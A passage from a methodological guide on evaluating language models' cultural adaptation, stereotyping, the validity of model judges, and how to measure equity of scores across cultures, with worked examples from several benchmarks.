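The earlier conversations never state the persona's culture, but they contain greetings such as "Namaste" and mentions of halal food. A reluctance to discuss some subject shows only in how the persona talks, while the persona directly states practices such as leaving decisions to elders. A model that overlooks one of these practices has therefore missed something the user told it.

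### Follow and avoid rates

For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation about how a reply should accommodate it. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each reply met each recommendation. The follow rate is the share of recommendations met for norms that personas follow, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms they avoid. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

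score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid).

The harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low, unlike an ordinary average. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models tested, had the following results.

| What the model sees | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.036 |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
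| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural hints step by step | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| The question and a list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

With the earlier conversations, the ordinary average of the two rates would be 29 per cent, which would obscure how rarely the model accommodated a norm that the persona follows. Three of the four combined scores match the harmonic mean of their two rates, but the first does not (its rates give about 0.065), so the separate rates are safer to use.

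The avoid rate is probably not a good measure of "stereotype resistance", the label Varadarajan and colleagues give it. GPT-5.2's avoid rate was already 47.3 per cent when the model received only the health question (first row of the table) and so had no information about the user to stereotype. A reply that does not mention culture will often suit someone who rejects a cultural norm. For example, one Chinese norm is to put off seeing a doctor until symptoms interfere with daily life. Standard advice to get checked early suits a persona who avoids this norm, whether or not the model has used any hints about them.

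Subtracting the first row shows more accurately how much the model adapted. The earlier conversations raised the avoid rate by 4.4 percentage points and the follow rate by 3.0, so almost all of the gap between 51.7 and 6.5 per cent existed before the model read anything about the user. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly conclude that the high avoid rates come mainly from default replies that lack cultural markers. They also call this default Western, but the scores alone cannot distinguish a Western reply from a general one.

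Listing the norms raised GPT-5.2's follow rate by 18.7 points over the question alone. DeepSeek-R1's follow rate also rose, from 2.3 to 23.7 per cent, but its avoid rate fell from 38.2 to 27.7 per cent. Similarly, Llama 90B's follow rate rose from 1.8 to 14.5 per cent, while its avoid rate fell from 39.7 to 25.5 per cent. The list stated which norms the persona rejects, but these two models may have worked those norms into their advice anyway, which would be stereotyping. Alternatively, the long list may have made their replies worse. Someone would have to read the replies to find out. The fifth model, Qwen 3.5, often produced no final answer when it had extra context, so its low scores there are weak evidence of how it handles culture.

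Even a follow rate of 22.2 per cent may be less of a failure than it looks. Chinese personas follow about eight norms on average, and a reply to a question about a rash that covered diet, traditional remedies, family decisions and a same-sex doctor would be tiresome to read. The researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90 per cent of the norms, but a good doctor would not necessarily mention every relevant norm. Nobody asked doctors who know these communities to answer the same questions, so there is no human follow rate for comparison.

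The grading is another limitation. Two people graded 50 replies and agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. The model judge agreed with one of them 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent. Two graders answering yes or no at random would agree half the time. These figures don't support Varadarajan and colleagues' description of their scoring as a "robust proxy" for human judgment. Under its instructions, the judge also counts advice to take medicine after the evening meal as accommodating the Ramadan fast, even if the reply never mentions fasting. Rules like this may explain why a model that knows nothing about the user can have a follow rate above zero.

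The same judge graded every row of the table, so some of these errors should cancel out when rows are compared. An increase of 18.7 points is probably real, but one of 3.0 points is much less certain. GPT-5.2 also wrote the earlier conversations and the recommendations, which may have made the test easier for it than for the other models.

### Adapting too much

A model can also read too much into a hint. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a first name as the only hint. The researchers took 30 popular names from each of 30 countries, told models "My name is" followed by the name, and then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. A model judge decided whether each reply presumed that the user belonged to the name's culture. Its decisions matched human labels 91 per cent of the time on 300 replies.

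Pawar and colleagues subtract a baseline:

effect of the name = share of presumptuous replies with the name − share without any name.

For clothing, the average share rose from 0.1 per cent without a name to 5 per cent with one. For traditions, it rose from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, so the name accounted for less than half of the second figure. The effect varied widely between cultures. Japanese, Korean and Indian names had some of the strongest effects, while Canadian, Swedish and Swiss names sometimes lowered the share.

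A single hint can mislead when several countries share a name. For users called James, 12.2 per cent of replies leaned towards the United States, 5.5 per cent towards the United Kingdom and 0.6 per cent towards Canada. The researchers also asked models to list the countries a name might come from, and then to choose one. For 92.5 per cent of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada as a possible origin but chose another country.

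This test counts a model's presumptions about the user, whether or not they are correct. A user called Takashi may be pleased with a suggestion of sushi, or may have grown up in São Paulo and want something else. Pawar and colleagues accept that some adaptation to names is welcome, and that deciding which adaptation is harmful requires a value judgment. CAPRI rewards models for using names as hints. In one of its conversations, a user called Antoine gives a French phone number, and the right answer gives the temperature in Celsius.

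The two tests are compatible if adapting should depend on both the strength of the evidence and the harm a mistake could do. A French phone number and a French name together are good evidence, and a user can easily spot a wrong unit. A name alone is weak evidence about someone's diet or religion, and a wrong guess may offend. When a model is unsure, it can often cover both possibilities, such as by writing "40 °C (104 °F)". CAPRI requires one number and one unit, so it doesn't allow this sensible answer.

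### Group averages and individuals

The risk is greatest for users who differ from others in their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure it using 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions: with no information about the respondent, with a profile giving details such as age, education and continent, or after an invented conversation with someone who fitted that profile. For each respondent, the researchers checked whether the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own were. If so, the model had treated that person as more typical of the group than they were. The answers of another group member, picked at random, would also be closer about half the time.

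GPT-5.1 pulled 80.8 per cent of respondents towards their group when given a profile, compared with 32.4 per cent after a conversation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversations preserve more of a person's individuality than profiles do. In a smaller check with 80 real conversations, the results for three of four models were in the same direction.

The measure should be reported with an accuracy figure. If a model is given only someone's age, education and continent, the group's typical answers are a reasonable guess, and a model that always made this guess would score close to 100 per cent. A model that answered at random could score very low without adapting to the individual. Conversations moved GPT-5.1's answers away from the group's typical answers without bringing them closer to the respondents' own. The correlation between the model's answers and respondents' own was 0.584 with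 no information, 0.613 with a profile, and 0.539 or 0.574 after a conversation, depending on its topic.

### Why one kind of hint is not enough

Different hints about the same group can lead to different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on requests for advice that should not depend on race, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. It signalled that American users were Black or White through a first name, earlier conversations, an explicit label or, for Black users, African American dialect.

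For each kind of hint, the researchers recorded how the answers shifted from those given without a hint, then compared the shifts. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of hint pointed to different groups, but only about 0.66 when different kinds of hint pointed to the same group. The form of the hint therefore affected the answers more than the group it pointed to. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some hints and White users with others.

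Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of hint across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. The responses were highly correlated overall but varied enough to change findings about bias. Tonneau and colleagues studied race and gender in one country, so the size of the effect may differ for national cultures. An evaluator should still use several kinds of hint and report the results for each separately.

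### A test that catches both failures

To catch both failures, a test needs users whom adaptation would help, users whom it would harm, and questions whose answers shouldn't depend on culture. The retailer in West Bengal could ask, "What should I buy my parents this October?" after each of these conversations except the last, which would use a different question.

| What the conversation reveals | What a good reply does | Failure it can expose |
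|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives general ideas or asks about the occasion | Provides the baseline |
| A delivery address in Kolkata and a mention of Durga Puja shopping | Suggests new clothes for the festival | Ignoring hints |
| The same address, and a remark that the family doesn't celebrate Durga Puja | Suggests gifts unconnected with the festival | Stereotyping |
| Only a Bengali first name | Doesn't assume a religion or a place | Reading too much into a name |
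| The same address and festival shopping, but the question is how to return a torn parcel | Gives the same instructions as with no hints | Needless adaptation |

Residents should decide what counts as a good reply, including whether a question back to the customer is acceptable. The retailer should separately ask the model to guess where the customer lives, to find out whether a bad reply comes from missing the hint or from not using it.

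It should then report the second and third rows separately. Suppose one assistant never mentions festivals, and its replies suit 5 per cent of the customers who celebrate Durga Puja and 95 per cent of those who don't. Another recommends festival clothes to nearly everyone, and its replies suit 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Both assistants average 50 per cent, and both have poor harmonic means (0.095 and 0.18). Only the separate rates show that the first assistant needs to use what customers tell it, while the second needs to stop treating them all alike.

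## Grading long answers with local readers and with models

If a customer in Kolkata asks the retailer's assistant for a note to go with a wedding gift, thousands of different replies would do. The same is true of stories and advice. Exact matching works for an emergency number, but a person or a model has to read these longer answers, because a good note and a clumsy one can contain the same facts, and a long reply can go wrong in a single sentence.

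| Grader | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Local readers | Mark whatever strikes them as wrong | They are slow and often disagree |
| Experts with a rubric | Add and deduct points for listed features | Every question needs its own rubric |
| Model judge | Reads the reply and marks errors or gives a score | It misses much of what local people notice |
| Automatic count | Lists the dishes, books or clothes in the reply and looks up their origin | It ignores how the reply uses them |

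### What a local reader notices

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted a thin description of an act (someone closes one eye) with a thick one (someone winks at a friend). Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) apply this contrast to grading in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They held workshops where 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India discussed AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. The participants' complaints fell into five groups.

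| Fault | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach |
| Specificity | Clothes meant to be Pakistani look more Arab |
| Coherence | Women at a press club, where they would go to protest, are dressed for a picnic |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard, which repeats a Western stereotype |

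Checking facts catches the first fault but few of the others. Participants often struggled to explain an objection beyond saying "there's a vibe", so a rubric written in advance would probably have missed it. They also disagreed with each other. In Pakistan, some wanted fewer women shown in traditional dress because they thought it made the country look backward, while others thought it represented most women fairly. Qadri and colleagues recommend group discussion, which helped people notice more. But a confident speaker can sway a group, so it is wise to collect individual judgments first, as these researchers did.

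*JuICE* (2026) extends the idea to text. In one example, a story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, treats the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Neither story contains a false statement, since Bangladesh has coffee shops and Indonesia has jasmine.

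### Counting cultural references

Software can grade far more text than people can if it only has to count. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, asked seven models in 13 languages for short texts, such as 50 words about a person from China having dinner. They collected 500 replies to each prompt. GPT-4o mini picked out the dishes, books or clothes mentioned, and a program looked up each one in Wikidata. An item has the same Wikidata number in every language, so "Peking duck" and its Chinese name count as one dish. This gives four scores:

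- Granularity is the share of items that are specific, such as a named dish instead of "vegetables".
- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Culture specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
- Consensus is the number of items that replies in two languages share, divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose the English texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Great Gatsby*, and the German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Culture specificity is 2/2 in English and 2/3 in German, and consensus is 1/4.

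Counting reveals repetition that nobody would notice from reading one text. Asked in English about an American's favourite book, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 replies. But a high score for culture specificity is not always good, because a model that has every Japanese character eat sushi would get the top score. Counting also cannot detect when a story gets a detail wrong, such as the scent of jasmine.

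Coverage is also a problem. Depending on the topic, 26 to 36 per cent of the items had no match in Wikidata. Zhao and colleagues found that models had invented many of these, but a real dish that no volunteer had entered would be dropped too. They also excluded Hausa and Yoruba because open models wrote those languages too badly to analyse, which is a reasonable technical decision but leaves out the users whom the models serve worst.

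### How JuICE collected errors

*JuICE* tests whether model judges can find the errors that local readers find. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They wrote 150 answers in English for each country, and another 150 in the local language for every country except the United States. The researchers had a model correct the grammar so that language mistakes would not dominate.

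The 44 annotators had each spent at least half their life in the country concerned. In the first stage, two of them read each answer separately, highlighted anything culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. In the second stage, the other annotator checked each error a person had found, and both annotators checked each error a model had found. An error was kept only if every checker agreed, which left 7,470 marked passages.

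The annotators often disagreed. They confirmed between 64 per cent (American answers) and 87 per cent (Bengali answers) of the errors their fellow annotator had marked. They accepted a larger share of the errors that models marked, 84 to 93 per cent depending on the country, language and model. One likely reason is that the models found more obvious errors. Thick errors made up 46.5 per cent of those that people found, compared with 39.1 per cent for Gemini and 24.0 per cent for GPT. The models' fluent explanations may also have persuaded some annotators.

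Most annotators came from universities. Thirteen of the 14 Bangladeshis were men and nine of the ten Koreans were women, so a difference between countries may partly reflect the annotators' gender.

### How many errors the judges found

Three measures describe a judge's performance. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in the combined score for CCBench. Suppose readers have confirmed ten errors in an answer, and a judge flags eight passages, four of which match. Precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/10 = 0.40, and

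F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.44.

*JuICE* counts two passages as a match when they share more than a fifth of the words that appear in either one. The table gives results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
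| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

These figures probably understate precision, because the list leaves out real errors that nobody marked or that one checker rejected. However, earlier Gemini and GPT models helped to compile the list, which may favour their successors. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the errors that people had found. The best recall was 0.48, so every judge missed more than half of them. The best F1 fell to 0.26, but this understates the judges' performance, since a judge now loses precision for flagging a genuine error that only a model had found. *JuICE* gives no human recall for comparison, because annotators confirmed errors that someone had already pointed out to them, and the paper does not report how many they had found independently.

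The judges did worst on thick errors. The six with the highest F1 scores found 38 to 69 per cent of factual errors about a culture, 25 to 55 per cent of errors of connotation, and 19 to 31 per cent of cases where essential context was missing. Accuracy alone would not have shown these failures, because most sentences contained no errors. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85 per cent of the time about whether a sentence contained an error, but found only 24 per cent of the faulty sentences.

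Automatic fact-checking did worse than any judge in the table. The researchers extracted cultural claims from the answers and looked for supporting evidence, which gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. One answer mentioned *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief, while describing funerals. The search confirmed the definition, but the annotators objected that *han* is a much broader historical feeling, not specifically about mourning the dead.

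### What a taxonomy and examples add

The researchers next gave Gemma 4 31B definitions of seven kinds of error and sample paragraphs with the errors marked. Recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.441, less than it varied between differently worded prompts. Recall rose more for thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). Giving the model only examples of thin errors lowered recall for four of the five thick categories.

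Various forms of this guidance raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall of thick cultural errors by 12 points on average but slightly lowered its F1. The guidance is worth using if a local reader will check what the judge flags, because the reader can dismiss false alarms but won't see errors the judge missed. It is a poor choice if the number of flags is used directly in a score.

### Experts with scoring rubrics

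With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to decide what matters in an answer. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 questions with rubrics, 70 about Egyptian and 33 about Iraqi culture and dialect. Three models answered the questions, and the experts graded 302 of the answers.

One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The names come from the words for red and green, the colours of the notes. A perfect answer earns 37 points, including 10 for each name and 8 for explaining the colours. The expert then deducts points for the errors in each answer. Meta's Muse Spark earned no points and lost 26, partly for offering a word that means 250 dinars. Its score was −26/37, or −70 per cent.

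Five models then graded the answers with the same rubrics, though none graded answers from its own company. Abdoli and colleagues report each judge's average deviation from the expert and its signed error, which shows whether the judge scored too high or too low overall. A judge that is 10 points too high on one answer and 10 too low on the next has an average deviation of 10 and a signed error of 0. GPT-5.4 came closest to the expert, with an average deviation of 10.2 points and a signed error of −1.1. Grok 4.3 had the largest deviation, 13.0 points, and Qwen Plus was the most lenient, with a signed error of +6.6. Four of the five judges were too lenient on average, and all five deviated more on cultural questions than on linguistic ones.

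These judges had a much easier task than those in *JuICE* because the rubric listed the errors that the expert had already found in the answer. A judge that marked every listed error as present would have got every deduction right. An evaluator who uses a judge to save experts' time will not have such a list.

The experts differed in strictness. On cultural questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 67 per cent for Egypt and 17 per cent for Iraq, but the Egyptian experts recorded fewer errors and passed answers more readily. Invented facts, which both strict and lenient graders should notice, were only 1.7 times as frequent in the Iraqi data as in the Egyptian data. Customs or terms attributed to the wrong place, which a lenient grader might let pass, were about 117 times as frequent. Abdoli and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gap to the models alone. Only one expert graded each answer,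 so the study did not measure how much two Iraqi experts would differ on the same answer.

### How a judge can hide or exaggerate a gap

If a model judge misses more errors in answers for one culture than for another, the difference in its scores will not match the difference in service. Suppose the retailer expands to Gujarat and wants to know whether its assistant writes equally well for both states. Local readers and a model judge each grade 100 answers per state.

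| | West Bengal | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Errors confirmed by readers | 120 | 180 |
| Passages flagged by the judge | 90 | 84 |
| Flagged passages that are real errors | 72 | 63 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.35 |

By the judge's count, Gujarat gets slightly better answers, although they contain half as many errors again. The retailer can correct for this when the judge grades a larger set:

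estimated errors = passages flagged × precision / recall.

If the judge flags 900 passages in 1,000 answers for West Bengal and 840 in 1,000 answers for Gujarat, the corrected estimates are 900 × 0.80 / 0.60 = 1,200 and 840 × 0.75 / 0.35 = 1,800. The correction works only if the readers are equally thorough in both states.

The distortion can also go the other way. In the first stage of *JuICE*, annotators marked an average of 2.4 errors per American answer and 2.9 per Bengali answer, while Gemini 3 Pro marked 1.6 per American answer and 9.5 per Bengali answer. Bengali answers therefore had slightly more errors than American ones by the human count, but about six times as many by Gemini's. The annotators accepted 91 per cent of the errors Gemini found in Bengali, so false alarms don't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that obvious language mistakes drew annotators' attention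 away from subtler cultural ones. Annotators may also have stopped marking every mistake in answers that had many.

Across 14 judges, the average F1 was lowest for American answers (0.21) and highest for Bengali ones (0.42). *JuICE* warns that this does not rank how well judges understand each culture, because thick errors made up a larger share of the total in the American answers than in any others, while the Bengali answers had many simple language mistakes. The warning is right, but comparisons between cultures are still distorted when judges detect errors better in some cultures' answers than in others.

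Model judges can grade the same content differently depending on its language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges parallel material in many languages and found inconsistent verdicts, with poor results in languages that have little training data. Neither larger models nor multilingual training made judges more consistent. The judges' average agreement across 25 languages was about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026).

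That survey examined 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or with established labels in at least one language, but some left out the languages where the judge was most likely to fail. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no comparison, including three that graded answers in low-resource languages.

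### Validating a judge for each culture

An evaluator should check the judge in each culture and language before relying on its scores.

1. Draw a random sample of about 100 answers per culture and language, covering every model and task in the comparison.
2. Have at least two local readers mark errors separately, without seeing a model's verdict, and then check each other's findings. Record their region, age and education.
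3. Compare how strict the groups of readers are by giving them all some of the same answers, with faults that need no local knowledge, such as a claim that contradicts an attached source.
4. Run the judge on the sample and calculate precision and recall for each culture, with thick and thin errors separate. If readers found 100 errors and the judge caught 50, the margin of error on recall is about 10 points either way, and wider if the errors cluster in a few answers.
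5. Calculate how many of one reader's errors the other found independently. This is the human figure to compare with the judge's recall.
6. Apply a rule chosen in advance. If recall is similar everywhere, the judge can grade the rest. If it differs, correct the counts. If the judge finds few of the thick errors in some culture, let people grade that culture.

The judge should come from a different company than the models it grades, since models tend to give their own writing higher scores. It also helps to use a second judge as a check and to repeat the validation when the judge's version changes. A regional model is not necessarily a better judge. In *JuICE*, models built for Korean or Indonesian did no better than the leading general models, even in those languages.

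If a reader needs ten minutes per answer, two readers will need about 33 hours in total to mark the sample for each culture. That is worthwhile before grading 50,000 answers. A retailer with only 200 answers to grade could have local readers mark them all, without using a model judge.

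## Measuring overall level and equity across cultures

After grading, an evaluator has a score for each culture and must summarize the scores in a few figures that help someone choose a model. Most published rankings use only the average. An evaluator can easily add a measure of equity, since economists have developed many for incomes, but each can mislead when applied to test scores.

### Seven measures and six places

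The shared task run by Ousidhoum and colleagues provides real scores to practise on. The table shows the percentage of short questions in the local language that GPT-4.1 (the baseline) and K-NLPers (the system of debating models) answered correctly. The figures illustrate the method, not the state of the art.

| Place and language | GPT-4.1 | K-NLPers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 53.2 | −11.4 |
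| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 36.4 | +5.2 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 44.0 | −2.0 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2 | 48.4 | −11.8 |
| France, French | 78.6 | 71.6 | −7.0 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 54.8 | +13.8 |

In the formulas below, x is the score of one place, n is the number of places, μ is the unweighted mean and σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). D is the average difference between two scores over all n² ordered pairs, including each place paired with itself. The weight w is each place's share of the total population, based on rough figures of 115 million for Egypt, 38 million for Morocco, 2 million for the Basque Country, 6 million for Bulgaria, 68 million for France and 5 million for Ireland.

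| Measure | Formula | GPT-4.1 | K-NLPers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | μ = Σx / n | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| Population-weighted mean | Σwx | 62.5 | 55.7 |
| Worst-group score | min x | 31.2 | 36.4 |
| Gap | max x − min x | 47.4 | 35.2 |
| Ratio of worst to best | min x / max x | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Coefficient of variation | σ / μ | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gini coefficient | D / 2μ | 0.17 | 0.12 |

For GPT-4.1, the average squared distance from the mean is 251.3, so σ is 15.9 and the coefficient of variation is 15.9 / 53.6 = 0.30. The score differences within the 15 pairs of places add up to 322.0. Each pair counts twice among the 36 ordered pairs, so D = 644 / 36 = 17.9, and the Gini coefficient is 17.9 / (2 × 53.6) = 0.17. Both measures are 0 when all the scores are equal.

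GPT-4.1 is ahead on both means, and K-NLPers on the other five measures. GPT-4.1 therefore has the better level and K-NLPers the better equity.

### What each measure misses

The plain mean hides the spread, because a loss of ten points in Morocco cancels out a gain of ten in France. It also gives the Basque Country the same weight as Egypt, which has more than fifty times as many people. Weighting by population corrects the second problem, but then small places have almost no effect on the result. Egypt and France have 78 per cent of the weight here, so K-NLPers' lead of 13.8 points in Irish adds only 0.3 points to its weighted mean. A country's population is also a poor guide to how many people will use the system in a given language. Most people in Ireland would use it in English, so a developer with usage data should weight by expected users instead.

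The worst-group score depends only on the lowest-scoring place. If GPT-4.1's score for Ireland fell from 41 to 32, its worst-group score would still be 31.2. The gap depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring places, and adding more places can only widen it or leave it unchanged. Over all 18 pairs of place and local language added for 2026, GPT-4.1's gap is 54.0 points instead of 47.4. A gap from a test of six countries is therefore not comparable with one from a test of sixty.

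The ratio of the lowest score to the highest has the same weakness, and it also depends on which score is treated as zero. In a multiple-choice test with four options, scores of 40 and 55 have a ratio of 0.73. Guessing would give 25, so the scores are 15 and 30 points above guessing, and the ratio of those margins is 0.50.

The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient use every score, but neither shows which places score lowest. If GPT-4.1's scores for France and Morocco were swapped, both coefficients would stay the same, as would every other measure in the table except the weighted mean. This is a good reason to publish the scores for each place, whatever else the report contains.

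The result can also depend on which places are included. Over all 18 pairs, four of them from Singapore, GPT-4.1 averages 61.7 and K-NLPers 59.3, a difference similar to the earlier one. But their coefficients of variation are 0.24 and 0.22, so most of K-NLPers' advantage in equity comes from the choice of the six places in the example. Better equity does not always come with lower accuracy. Over the six places, the winning entry, king001, has a mean of 54.7, a worst-group score of 32.0 and a gap of 40.6 points. It beats GPT-4.1 on every measure except the weighted mean.

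### Equal because everyone is badly served

Model R in the first section scored 30 in both countries, so it has perfect equity by the gap, the ratio, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making people more equal by making the better-off worse off, and an evaluator who rewards a small gap will also reward levelling down. K-NLPers' gap is 12.2 points smaller than GPT-4.1's, with 5.2 points of the difference coming from a better score in Morocco. The other 7.0 points come from a worse score in France, which doesn't help anyone in Morocco.

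Two current models can also have almost the same Gini coefficient, and so look equally fair, when one would serve speakers much better than the other. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali et al., 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. On the benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, Sarvam-30B and Aya Expanse 32B had Gini coefficients across languages of 0.110 and 0.112, but mean scores of 0.354 and 0.562. With reasoning tests included and languages grouped by how much data exists for them, Aya averaged 0.473 on the group with the least data, which was higher than Sarvam-30B's average of 0.448 on the group with the most.

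Uppadhyay and colleagues also warn that these measures can be small even when the gaps between languages are large. The lowest Gini coefficient on the knowledge and understanding tests was 0.064, for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, yet the gap between that model's best and worst languages averaged 36 per cent of its mean score. Incomes can differ a thousandfold, but test scores fall within a much narrower range, which limits how high their Gini coefficient can go. If every score lies between 50 and 100, it cannot exceed about 0.17. Readers used to income statistics, where a Gini coefficient of 0.3 is ordinary, will therefore probably mistake 0.064 for near-perfect equality.

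One remedy is to combine level and equity in a single figure. Uppadhyay and colleagues list an index from the economist Amartya Sen:

welfare = μ × (1 − Gini).

On this index, the first section's model P (60 and 60) scores 60, Q (90 and 30) scores 45, and R (30 and 30) scores 30, which is a sensible order. Across the six places, GPT-4.1 scores 44.7 and K-NLPers scores 45.5, so K-NLPers ranks higher on the index even though GPT-4.1 has the higher mean.

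The index equals a weighted mean whose weights depend on rank. With six places, the worst score has a weight of 11/36, the next worst 9/36, and so on down to 1/36 for the best. Someone who cares more or less about the worst-served places would choose other weights and might prefer GPT-4.1. The index is useful for sorting a long list of models, but it builds in a value judgment that most readers won't notice.

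### Small gaps in accuracy, large gaps in errors

Suppose a model answers correctly 98 per cent of the time for one culture and 94 per cent for another. People in the second group get wrong answers three times as often, 6 per cent of the time compared with 2 per cent, even though the ratio of worst to best accuracy is 0.96, which looks close to equal. The coefficient of variation is 0.02 for accuracy and 0.50 for error rates.

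GPT-4.1's multiple-choice scores for the same six places show how far the two views can diverge.

| | Short answers, local language | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|
| Best place | France, 78.6 | Bulgaria, 99.2 |
| Worst place | Morocco, 31.2 | Morocco, 84.9 |
| Gap in points | 47.4 | 14.3 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Errors in worst place for each error in best | 3.2 | 20 |

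By the coefficient of variation, the multiple-choice results are six times as equal. By the ratio of errors, they are six times as unequal. Neither calculation is wrong. As scores approach 100, relative gaps in accuracy have to shrink, while ratios of errors can become enormous because they involve dividing by a number close to zero. (Bulgaria's error rate was 0.77 per cent, so a handful of questions would change the ratio a lot.)

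The same problem affects claims of progress. If a new version halves the first model's errors, the scores rise from 98 and 94 to 99 and 97. A developer could then truthfully report either that the gap has narrowed from 4 points to 2 or that the second group still gets three times as many wrong answers as the first.

The gap in percentage points is the safest figure to report first because it is the same size for accuracy and for errors. If a wrong answer can hurt someone, as with medicines or emergency numbers, the report should also compare error rates. On a hard test that most models fail, the ratio of correct answers is more informative, because error rates of 70 and 90 per cent sound similar even though the first means three times as many correct answers.

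### Properties an equity measure should have

Economists and engineers have tried to choose between measures by first agreeing on what properties a good one should have. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) applied this approach to language models in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, a study of English and the 22 languages with official status in India's constitution. They took six properties from Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), which covers how to measure whether a few numbers in a set account for most of its total.

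| Property | What it requires of a measure of inequality |
|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving points from a high-scoring language to a low-scoring one lowers it, if the first stays ahead |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying every score by the same number does not change it |
| Rising tide | Adding the same number of points to every score lowers it |
| Cloning | Counting every language twice does not change it |
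| Bill Gates | When one language is far enough ahead, raising its score further raises it |
| Babies | Adding a language with a score of zero raises it |

The gap fails several of these. Moving five points from Bulgaria to Ireland would leave GPT-4.1's gap at 47.4, and so would adding ten points everywhere. Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient because it was the only measure in Hurley and Rickard's comparison with all six properties. It is not the only one that exists, however. The coefficient of variation has them too, provided that σ is calculated by dividing by n and not by n − 1. This follows from the identity

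1 + (σ / μ)² = n × Σx² / (Σx)²,

since each of the six changes moves the right-hand side in the required direction or leaves it alone. The properties therefore give no reason to prefer one coefficient to the other.

Scale invariance is less attractive for accuracy than for incomes, where inequality should not depend on whether one counts in rupees or dollars. If a model lost half its correct answers in every language, its Gini coefficient would stay the same. The gap between languages would be even more misleading, because it would halve and look like progress. The Bill Gates property hardly matters for accuracy, because no language can score more than 100 per cent.

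The Babies property affected the study's own Gini coefficients. Most of the 23 languages had no test data for most tasks, and Khanuja and colleagues counted those languages as zero. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, only English, Hindi and Urdu had test data. If those three had equal scores and the other 20 had zero, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 3/23 = 0.87. The three models in the main comparison got 0.87 or 0.88. For question answering, which had data in four languages, the same calculation gives 0.83, which is what all three models got.

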